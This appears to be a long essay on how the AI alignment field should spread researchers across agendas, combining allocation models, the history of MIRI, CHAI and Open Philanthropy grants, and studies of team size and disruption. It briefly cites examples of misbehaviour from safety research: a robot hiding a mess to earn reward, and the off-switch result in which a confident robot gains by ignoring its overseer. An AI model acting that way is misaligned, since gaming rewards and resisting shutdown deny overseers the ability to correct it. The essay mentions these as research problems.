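A field that shares every result can also abandon a good idea all at once, as medical researchers did with stomach ulcers. Some had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and saw no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation and concentrated on stomach acid. About thirty years later Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published evidence that bacteria were the main cause, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for it.

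The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to introduce a model he published in 2010. Each simulated scientist chooses between two methods, one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time. In each round she makes 1,000 attempts with the method she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion from her own results and those of her contacts.

In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw everything. In the fully connected groups, an unlucky run of results could lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody was producing the evidence that would have revealed the mistake. Strong initial opinions gave similar protection, and when they were very strong, the fully connected groups did best. But scientists who had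 very strong opinions and also saw few results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity only long enough to test the alternatives properly.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) objects that the benefit of limited communication isn't robust to changes in the model's settings. Zollman's settings do make learning very hard. In 1,000 attempts, the better method is expected to have one more success than the other, while chance typically moves each total by about 16. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that models of this kind could provide evidence about real science if they passed two types of robustness analysis. It tries this approach with a model based on Zollman's and a historical case.

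Alignment is probably at the hard end of the range, because a single experiment on today's systems seldom settles whether an agenda will work on much more capable ones. If so, Zollman's model is a reason to keep a few people on an agenda after one influential negative result. The model doesn't determine how many such agendas a field can support, and it leaves out the effort groups put into keeping up with one another, which becomes a serious burden when there are many groups.

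### From two approaches to many

Kitcher's first curve can be used to calculate how many approaches to support when there are more than two to choose from. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured its inputs for alignment.

Rank the possible agendas by promise, and let *p*ⱼ be the chance that agenda *j* is the right one. At most one is right. If *n*ⱼ people work on the right agenda, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*cn*ⱼ). The field's total chance of success is the sum over all agendas of

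*p*ⱼ × (1 − e^(−*cn*ⱼ))

One more person on agenda *j* adds about *c* × *p*ⱼ × e^(−*cn*ⱼ). In the best allocation this gain is the same on every agenda that has staff, since otherwise the field could do better by moving someone. Writing the common gain as *c* × *m* and solving for staff gives

*n*ⱼ = (1/*c*) × ln(*p*ⱼ/*m*)

An agenda whose promise is below the cut-off *m* gets no researchers. As the number of researchers grows, the established agendas become more crowded, *m* falls, and less promising agendas become worth starting. With only two agendas, this is Kitcher's formula.

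Agenda number *K* opens when *m* has fallen to *p*ₖ. The headcount is then (1/*c*) times the sum of ln(*p*ⱼ/*p*ₖ) over the more promising agendas. This sum depends only on ratios of promise, so the field's overall chance of success doesn't affect how many agendas to support. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment should support the same number if they agree on the agendas' relative promise.

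What does matter is how fast promise falls down the list. Suppose it falls geometrically, with each agenda *r* times as promising as the one above. Then agenda *K* opens at a headcount of

*K*(*K* − 1) × ln(1/*r*) ÷ 2*c*

and breadth grows roughly as the square root of headcount. Suppose instead that promise falls as a power of rank, so that *p*ⱼ is proportional to 1/*j*^*s*. Agenda *K* then opens at

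(*s*/*c*) × (*K* ln *K* − ln *K*!)

which for large *K* is close to *sK*/*c*, and breadth grows in proportion to headcount. The table takes *c* = 0.1, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 2.

| Headcount | Agendas, geometric fall | Average depth | Agendas, power-law fall | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| 600 | 23 | 26 | 32 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 52 | 58 | 153 | 20 |

In the earlier notation, where breadth grows as headcount to the power *a*, the geometric list gives *a* = 0.49 between 50 and 3,000 people, so a growing field should divide its new people about equally between breadth and depth. The power-law list gives *a* = 0.89 over the whole range and 0.97 from 600 people upwards. In that case an average of about 20 people per agenda is enough, and almost all further growth should go into new agendas.

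The absolute numbers depend on the product of *c* and headcount, so if agendas responded to staff a fifth as quickly, 3,000 people would support only as many agendas as 600 do in the table. This makes it hard to judge whether the 74 agendas that Arb Research listed for 2025, when McAleese counted about 600 FTEs, were too many. That total is higher than both figures in the table's middle row, but a higher *c* or a coarser way of sorting agendas would remove the excess.

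The number of agendas to support also depends on how an agenda's value rises with its staff. If it rises with the logarithm of staff instead, the first fraction of a person adds an enormous amount of value, so every agenda gets a share of the researchers in proportion to its promise. The number supported is then limited only by how many agendas anyone has thought of. Kitcher's curve is less extreme, but some agendas still get tiny staffs under it. In the geometric case with 50 people, the seventh agenda gets about half a person, which is hardly enough to make it viable.

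### What it costs to open an agenda

A new agenda needs someone to lead it, and often engineers to build tools before anyone can run an experiment. Suppose that every agenda needs ten people just to operate, and that only staff beyond those ten improve its chance of success. A field of 50 people could support at most five agendas, but five would leave nobody to do the research, and the best number in this model is two.

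| Headcount | Geometric fall: no set-up cost | With set-up cost | Power-law fall: no set-up cost | With set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 600 | 23 | 15 | 32 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 52 | 43 | 153 | 74 |

On the geometric list, the set-up requirement removes five of the seven agendas from the field of 50 people but only nine of the 52 from the field of 3,000. The number of agendas therefore grows faster between those sizes, from two to 43, and *a* for that range is about 0.75 instead of 0.49. A field could be right to run two agendas when it is small and to open new ones quickly later. On the power-law list, the requirement affects the large field most, because most of its 153 agendas already had few people.

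Ten people is a lot for some agendas, such as the learning-theoretic agenda, which has a staff of three, but may be about right for one that trains and tests large models. Because theoretical agendas need fewer people to start, theory tends to be the better choice when a field is small, even if experimental agendas are somewhat more promising.

### When the plan needs every part

All these figures treat agendas as rivals. If a plan needs several complementary agendas to succeed, as UK AISI's argument for debate needs all four of its claims, the chances multiply instead of adding:

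(1 − e^(−*cn*₁)) × (1 − e^(−*cn*₂)) × …

Leaving any part unstaffed reduces the product to zero. If the parts respond to staff equally quickly, the best allocation gives each the same number of people, even when one claim is much less likely to be true than another. Breadth then equals the number of parts, so *a* = 0 and all growth goes into depth.

A field can be too small to complete a plan with many parts. If *c* is 0.1 and every claim is true, 50 people have a 10 per cent chance of completing a five-part plan and practically no chance of completing one with 20 parts. With 600 people, the five-part plan is almost certain to succeed and the 20-part plan has a 36 per cent chance.

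Whether agendas are rivals or complements also affects how researchers should be divided when one agenda progresses faster than the other. Suppose there are 15 people to divide between two agendas, one of which responds to staff five times as quickly as the other (*c* = 0.1 and 0.02). All 15 should work on the quicker agenda if the two are equally promising rivals, but eight or nine should work on the slower one if the plan needs both.

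Real plans can combine rival approaches with necessary parts. In UK AISI's plan, interpretability and learning theory could be rival ways of defending the claim about training, so a larger field could support both within that part. There may also be several rival plans, each with its own necessary parts. A five-part plan would then have almost no chance of success with 10 people, a 10 per cent chance with 50 and a 48 per cent chance with 100, much like Kitcher's critical-mass methods. A field with several such plans would do better to staff one properly before starting the next.

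### The next-best untried agenda

Where agendas are rivals, whether the number worth supporting grows with the square root of the field's size or in proportion to it depends on how much less promising each new agenda is than the one before. On the geometric list, each is 20 per cent less promising. On the power-law list, the second agenda is 75 per cent less promising than the first, which is why a field of 50 should support only four. The drop shrinks further down that list, and the thirty-third agenda is only 6 per cent less promising than the thirty-second.

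Without set-up costs, the two lists support the same number of agendas, 16, when the field has about 280 people. A smaller field doesn't lose much by being wrong about which list it has. At 3,000 people, one list supports three times as many agendas as the other. The best ideas already have plenty of staff by then, so studying the popular agendas more closely won't show which list the field has.

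Estimates of an untried agenda's promise are mostly guesswork. Studies of returns in established sciences offer indirect evidence, and Nelson's advice to fund an inexpensive early look is still the most practical suggestion in this literature. Someone may also propose a new agenda that is more promising than most of those already listed. Whether 3,000 researchers should be spread over 50 agendas or 150 therefore depends on how promising the next-best untried agenda is.

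## 2015 to 2019: a few dozen researchers and a handful of agendas

Between 2015 and 2020, the alignment field grew from a few dozen full-time researchers to roughly a hundred. They worked on about six main agendas, most with only a few people each. A field this small could support six agendas because much of its early work was mathematics, which one or two people can do without equipment.

### What people worked on

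The oldest agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its *agent foundations* agenda is about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Unlike a chess program, which can represent the whole board and isn't on it, an AI system acting in the real world is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other.

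MIRI studied, among other problems, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Before computing a distant digit of pi, a sensible person gives each possible digit a 10 per cent chance, but ordinary probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be certain of the right one. MIRI's 2016 answer, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market where efficient programs bet on mathematical claims. The prices are reasonable if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

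Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, didn't expect such theorems to show anyone how to build a safe system. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) he wrote that the aim was to clear up confusion about ideas such as optimisation, so that later developers could state the alignment problem precisely. Few people were suited to this work, because MIRI needed mathematicians whose research taste closely matched its own. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became the field's largest funder, that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. He would have spent any further money on prizes.

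In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that people could study in the machine-learning systems of the day. Its running example is a cleaning robot:

- it might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects);
- it might hide a mess because it earns its reward for seeing none (reward hacking);
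- its owner can't check every job (scalable oversight);
- it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods (unsafe exploration);
- habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

The list had no team of its own, since its authors hoped that other machine-learning researchers would take up the problems.

One of the six, Paul Christiano, was also developing *amplification*, a way to supervise models on questions too hard for their supervisors. Suppose a person can answer a hard question if somebody first answers ten easier ones. She gives the ten to a weak model and combines its answers. Developers then train the model to produce her combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. After three rounds, the model imitates a person who can draw on 1,000 answers from the original model. The method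 fails if important questions can't be split up, or if small errors grow as the person combines answers.

Christiano also worked on debate, which has the same purpose. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI, tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that was given only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random, and 89 per cent when two competing systems chose them, each arguing for a different digit.

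At Berkeley, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) studied *value learning*, in which a machine treats human preferences as something it has to find out. In the version that Russell and three colleagues published in 2016, a person and a robot both score points according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. A follow-up paper showed why such a robot might let someone switch it off. If *U* is the value of a planned action to the person, and switching off is worth zero, a robot that acts at once expects E[*U*]. One that waits for a person who knows *U* expects

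E[max(*U*, 0)]

which is never less. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. But people make mistakes, and if the person judges wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. A robot that is already certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting.

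Nobody published staff counts by agenda, but the authors of the main papers give a rough idea of how many people each one had.

| Agenda | Authors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 7, on four papers from 2015–16 | MIRI parted with the team in 2024 |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda | 4 | Its leader and one other author left within about a year |
| *Concrete Problems* | 6 | Other groups took up the problems separately |
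| Amplification | 3 | Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 |
| Debate | 3 | Irving left for DeepMind, and later joined UK AISI |
| Value learning at CHAI | 4 | Work continued at Berkeley |

The table has 27 places but only 22 people. Christiano and Amodei each fill three.

### When one person leaves

MIRI's machine-learning agenda shows how quickly a small agenda could end. MIRI (2016) planned to split its time between agent foundations and the machine-learning agenda, led by Jessica Taylor. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight research areas, including how to train a system to notice when its training examples leave a case ambiguous. By July 2017, Taylor and her co-author Patrick LaVictoire had left, and the agenda had shrunk even though MIRI had gained four full-time researchers. MIRI explained in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017)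 that its priorities had shifted to reflect these staff changes.

MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) gives another reason for cutting the agenda back: its problems looked less tractable than MIRI's others. MIRI's scores for its own progress fit this. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, most of the work on the agenda fell under error tolerance and value specification. On a scale of 1 to 5, MIRI gave itself 1 for error tolerance and 2 for value specification in 2016, compared with 5 for logical uncertainty. But an agenda with four authors and about a year of work could easily have scored badly because it had too few people.

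An agenda can also follow a researcher to a new employer, as debate followed Irving. When the team at UK AISI published its debate agenda in 2025, he was one of the institute's senior scientists. Whether an agenda this small continued depended on one researcher staying interested and finding an employer who shared the interest.

Small teams also made replication unlikely. An agenda with three or four people could hardly spare one to repeat its experiments, and people on other agendas had their own work to do. This mattered less for mathematical work, because any competent mathematician can check a proof, though it is much harder to check whether the theorem matters for alignment.

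### Who could judge the work

Open Philanthropy tried to answer that question about agent foundations in 2016. MIRI chose five recent results for review. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

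The four advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had all co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the people best placed to criticise one agenda had recently written another. Their criticism wasn't necessarily wrong, and Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, tended to be the most favourable of the four. But the field had very few people who understood an agenda well and had no stake in it or in an alternative. Open Philanthropy found just one outside reviewer for the most technical of the papers, and that reviewer was impressed.

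MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a poor review was weak evidence about the agenda, and Open Philanthropy treated its own conclusions as uncertain. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead.

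A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, even though most of its advisers' opinions still counted against MIRI's approach. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy was also less worried by then that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

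Other observers disagreed about what the field lacked. Open Philanthropy wanted more researchers and a greater variety of approaches, and its staff and advisers thought safety work would go best if done close to cutting-edge AI research. Soares thought that most people motivated by safety were busy with outreach or attracting others, and that too few were attacking the central problem directly. He named Christiano as an exception.

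Donors who weren't specialists relied on a few people who read the field's output. In late 2017 the Future of Life Institute passed on recommendations from five people to donate to MIRI. Three were bloggers, and the other two, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, had investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy. The writer Larks reviewed the year's alignment papers each December. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but declined to in 2018 because it was disclosing too little of its work.

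### Many small grants, then a few large ones

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, ran the field's first big grant round in 2015. It chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and gave them about $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. MIRI received $250,000 over three years, which it expected to cover three workshops and several researcher-years (*July 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). A grant of that size can pay for the cheap early look that Nelson recommended, but it won't staff an agenda for long.

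Open Philanthropy then made much larger grants to a few institutions.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | — |
| CHAI | 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million |
| Berkeley, a separate safety project | October 2017 | $1,450,016 over four years | $0.4 million |
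| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |

These five grants total $41.3 million, almost six times the Future of Life Institute's round. OpenAI received $30 million, or 73 per cent, but that share overstates how concentrated alignment funding was. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* notes that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI. Open Philanthropy also obtained a seat on OpenAI's board, with joint oversight of its safety work (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It is unclear how much of the $30 million went to amplification or debate.

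Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* argues mainly that an academic centre would help establish safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it. These reasons for the CHAI grant had little to do with any one agenda. Because so few institutions existed, funding one was also a way to produce future researchers.

### MIRI's second attempt

In 2015 MIRI said it might run several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. Two years later it had the money, and it started new directions based on separate ideas from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. They hoped to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments to reduce error, with a method whose results people could understand from the start. Unlike agent foundations, this work could use good engineers from many backgrounds,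 so MIRI could expand it faster.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that insights about alignment might help others build dangerous systems sooner, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty attracting staff and donors, but thought the policy would speed up research overall.

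MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 and, according to MIRI (2024), $7.7 million in 2020. By early 2020 its research team had grown to about 20 people, between an eighth and a quarter of the estimated field. In late 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. In December 2020, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon they expected very capable AI.

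Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale while MIRI looked for a better plan, but MIRI didn't find one its leaders believed in. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. That June MIRI parted with the agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available.

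Not everyone on the team had lost faith in the work. Abram Demski planned to continue much the same research and asked readers to support him through the crowdfunding site Patreon. He also disagreed with MIRI about secrecy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, which he thought slowed it down considerably.

### Whether the concentration was a mistake

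The 2017 programme is the stronger evidence against concentrating people in one place. MIRI expanded it before outsiders could see any results, and largely closed it when two people lost hope, although others on the staff still believed in parts of the theory. Soares didn't know whether the programme failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. A second team working separately might have helped to answer that, since it would probably have made different mistakes. Other researchers couldn't learn much from the failure because MIRI kept the details private.

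Agent foundations had the same leaders and left much more behind. MIRI published much of the work, people outside the core team extended it, and several researchers continued after MIRI stopped paying them. In comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk". The employee thought a later push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee isn't a neutral judge, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less impressed in 2016. Still, the contrast suggests that publishing results and having several people who can continue the work may matter more than an agenda's share of the field.

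Supporting MIRI arguably also added breadth. The other agendas mostly assumed that advanced AI would grow out of existing machine learning, while MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could align systems built that way. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI partly for this unusual view, and thought MIRI generally wasn't drawing people away from places where they would have done more good. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's leaders gave a similar reason for ending their support for agent foundations in 2024. The agenda was most useful as insurance in case AI developed slowly, so the money spent on it looks worse now that AI has developed fast.

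The most widely used alignment method of the period came from outside MIRI. In 2017 Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies later adopted for their language models. The companies might have developed it anyway, since it makes products more useful, but alignment researchers wouldn't have contributed to it if they had all been working on agent foundations.

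Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6 million in general-support grants between 2016 and 2020, enough for about 77 projects at the average size of the 2015 grants. Spreading the money that widely would have been difficult. Each project would have needed someone with an idea worth testing and the ability to lead the work, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of few people working on these risks full time.

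## 2009 to 2021: studies of what growth does to a science

Physics, biology and computing outgrew alignment's present size long ago. Researchers who study science have used records of these fields' papers, patents and staff to measure quantities that the allocation models had to assume, such as how quickly the contribution of each extra researcher falls as a field grows. Most of the records come from fields much larger than alignment, so some of the results apply to alignment better than others.

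### What each extra researcher adds

Economists define research productivity as the rate of progress on some outcome divided by the number of researchers working on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found it falling in every area they studied. In their best-known case, manufacturers doubled the density of computer chips about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do it as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they put the fall at about 7 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent for crop yields, with a similar figure for research on cancer and heart disease.

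Progress here means percentage improvement, which makes a decline easy to find. A field that adds the same amount of knowledge every year counts as slowing down, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. Alignment has no agreed outcome to measure in percentages, and none of its agendas has been through decades of steady improvement. A funder can therefore learn little about alignment from the rates of decline, although one likely reason for them, that researchers solve the easier problems first, may well apply to alignment too.

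Opening new lines of research doesn't necessarily stop the decline. In the late 1990s several economists suggested that extra researchers might spread over a growing range of products, leaving the number per product and each researcher's productivity unchanged. In the notation used earlier, that is *a* = 1. Bloom and colleagues found productivity falling within individual product lines too. They also tried the opposite assumption, that all growth comes from new products, and the US economy still needed 23 times the research effort of the 1930s to grow at little more than half the rate. However, the same researchers might have achieved even less by staying with the old products.

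Some of the decline may come from how much people must learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) documented in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing. He attributed both trends to what he called the burden of knowledge. Technical alignment is only a little over a decade old, so newcomers should have little of its own literature to learn, though most also have to learn machine learning.

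Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Growth models often include this in a formula for the number of new ideas per year:

*new ideas* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. The exponent *λ* describes duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If *λ* is 0.5, they produce only about 1.41 times as many (2^0.5).

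| *λ* | Output if headcount doubles | Output if headcount grows from 600 to 3,000 | Productivity at which new agendas match deeper old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.4 times | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.2 times | 41% |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 3.3 times | 68% |
| 1 | 2 times | 5 times | 100% |

The last column assumes that people duplicate work only within an agenda. Suppose a field has ten equal agendas with ten people each, *λ* is 0.5, and 100 more people arrive. If they join the existing agendas, output rises by 41 per cent. If they start ten new ones, output rises by more than that as long as the new agendas are more than 41 per cent as productive as the old ones.

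Estimates of *λ*, mostly based on patents and national research budgets, vary widely and average about 0.2. At that value, new agendas would be worth opening even if they were much worse than existing ones. But companies competing for patents hide their work, which probably causes more duplication than in alignment, where people publish much of what they do. Nobody has estimated *λ* for alignment. The formula also makes the first person on an agenda the most productive, which can't be right for work that needs a team.

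Duplication is less wasteful when nobody knows which attempt will succeed. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani showed this in 2011 with data from 9,661 software contests. Extra competitors made everyone try less hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort mattered more on fairly predictable problems, but the better chance of an exceptional solution outweighed it on more uncertain ones. This result applies to single problems, whatever the size of the field, and most alignment problems are uncertain. But contest organisers can score every entry and keep the best, which nobody can yet do reliably for alignment research.

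### Distinct ideas and published papers

A field can publish many more papers without covering many more topics. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, tried to measure the range of topics covered. She split the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into short phrases and counted how many were different in each batch of 10,000 (roughly 3,000 articles' worth). Because every batch is the same size, publishing more papers doesn't by itself raise the count.

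The number of papers per year rose 100-fold to 1,000-fold over the periods she studied, while the number of distinct phrases per batch rose only by a factor of a few. During the Second World War, the American physics journals published a fifth as much as before, but their range of topics didn't shrink. The range grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was flat.

If "a few" means three, these figures put *a* between 0.16 and 0.24, using phrases as a proxy for agendas and papers as a proxy for people. That range is probably too low. A literature 100 times as large has room for many rare topics that a single batch of 3,000 articles would miss, so the total number of topics must have grown faster than the number per batch. Milojević's results show that breadth doesn't automatically keep pace with publishing, but they can't be used to estimate *a* for alignment.

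Her method also needs at least 1,000 phrases, or about 300 articles, and becomes fully reliable only at ten times that number. Arb Research collected about 800 links for its 2025 survey, so alignment has only recently become large enough for a rough measurement. The history of biomedicine may be more useful. Its range of topics widened fastest in the 1960s, when funding rose sharply and researchers arrived from chemistry, physics and computer science. Milojević linked the widening to these changes by their timing alone, but the pattern suggests that a field's breadth depends partly on where its new researchers come from.

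### Small teams and large teams

The best-known argument for keeping research groups small comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, who analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They wanted to know whether later researchers treat a paper as a replacement for earlier work or as an addition to it. Their disruption index is

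*D* = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. A paper that completely replaces its predecessors scores 1. A paper that later authors always cite alongside them scores −1, and Wu and colleagues call such work developmental.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 version of the study, reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were 72 per cent more likely to be highly disruptive. About two-thirds of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared small-team and large-team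 papers by the same author and controlled for topic. The sociologist John Walsh pointed out in The Conversation that the effect appears between one and ten people, which is the range that matters for most alignment organisations.

In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans said funders should act more like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". But in his own data, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged major government funding. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers might prefer safe proposals, or that small teams might commit to a plan when applying. A funder who splits a budget into small grants may therefore not get the benefits seen in small teams generally.

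Critics have attacked the index itself. Larger teams cite more references, and a paper with a long reference list is more likely to be cited alongside one of its references, which lowers its score. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) corrected for the growth of reference lists, put the effect of team size at 0.09 standard deviations, and called it inconsequential for policy. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that small teams remain more disruptive after controls for reference length, citations and date. They added that counting only the first five years of citations can reverse the result, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its effect.

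In October 2026, Huang and Xie reversed the finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, using 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, the disruption index rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. This index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also identifies Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs much better than the old one does.

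The same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argued in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index scores important work as disruptive even when it isn't. If 1,000 papers cite a paper and only 100 have ever cited one of its references, at most 100 can cite both, so the score for that reference can't fall below 0.8, whatever the paper contributed. A famous paper with many obscure references will therefore look disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

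This objection also weakens the test against Nobel papers, since an index that favors famous papers will score Nobel papers highly. Lin and colleagues defended only part of the original claim with new data. They found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams more often produce strongly developmental work. They did not show in that comparison that small teams more often produce strongly disruptive work, which is the part that matters for starting new ideas. The evidence now supports, at most, a weak preference for small teams.

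The evidence is even weaker for alignment. Wu and colleagues found exceptions in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the data covered only journals. A "team" in all these studies is also just the list of authors on one paper. An agenda with 100 researchers may consist of thirty small teams, so evidence in favor of small teams doesn't support having many agendas.

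Milojević reached a related result without using citations, by comparing the range of topics in equal-sized batches of papers. In physics and astronomy, papers by single authors and small teams covered as wide a range as the whole field. Papers by teams of ten covered 85 per cent of that range, and physics papers with more than 100 authors covered 35 per cent. When she replaced some single-author physics papers with papers by large teams, the range shrank, so the large teams weren't covering topics that the individuals had missed. In biomedicine, teams of three to five covered the widest range, probably because few people can run a laboratory alone. Experimental work on language models may resemble biomedicine more than theoretical physics in this respect.

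### New ideas in a crowded field

The size of the whole field may matter more than the size of its teams. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year.

| Papers per year | Share with a disruption index above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
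|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between the rankings of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. A successful paper took about nine years to join the most-cited 0.1 per cent in small fields, where it gained readers gradually, but typically less than a year in the largest. In the largest fields, a paper that didn't succeed at once rarely succeeded later.

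Chu and Evans offered two explanations. First, readers who have too much to read rely on papers they already know, so authors present their work as additions to those papers. Second, when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention and none spreads across the field.

The rankings don't depend on the contested index that the disruption figures use. Age is a more serious problem for them, because fields tend to grow as they get older. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separated the effects of age and size. With the year held constant, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures above imply a rise of about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so field size explains perhaps a third of the pattern. Stable rankings needn't mean stagnation. The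 most-cited paper in molecular biology describes a laboratory method from 1976, and it has kept first place since 1982 while the field has changed enormously.

Alignment is near the bottom of this range, if Arb Research's 800 links are a fair guide to its annual output. At 20 per cent growth a year, it would take about 14 years to reach 10,000 papers. The worst effects occur in fields 100 times its size. But alignment researchers also read and publish in machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data, so they may face the problems of a large field before alignment itself is large.

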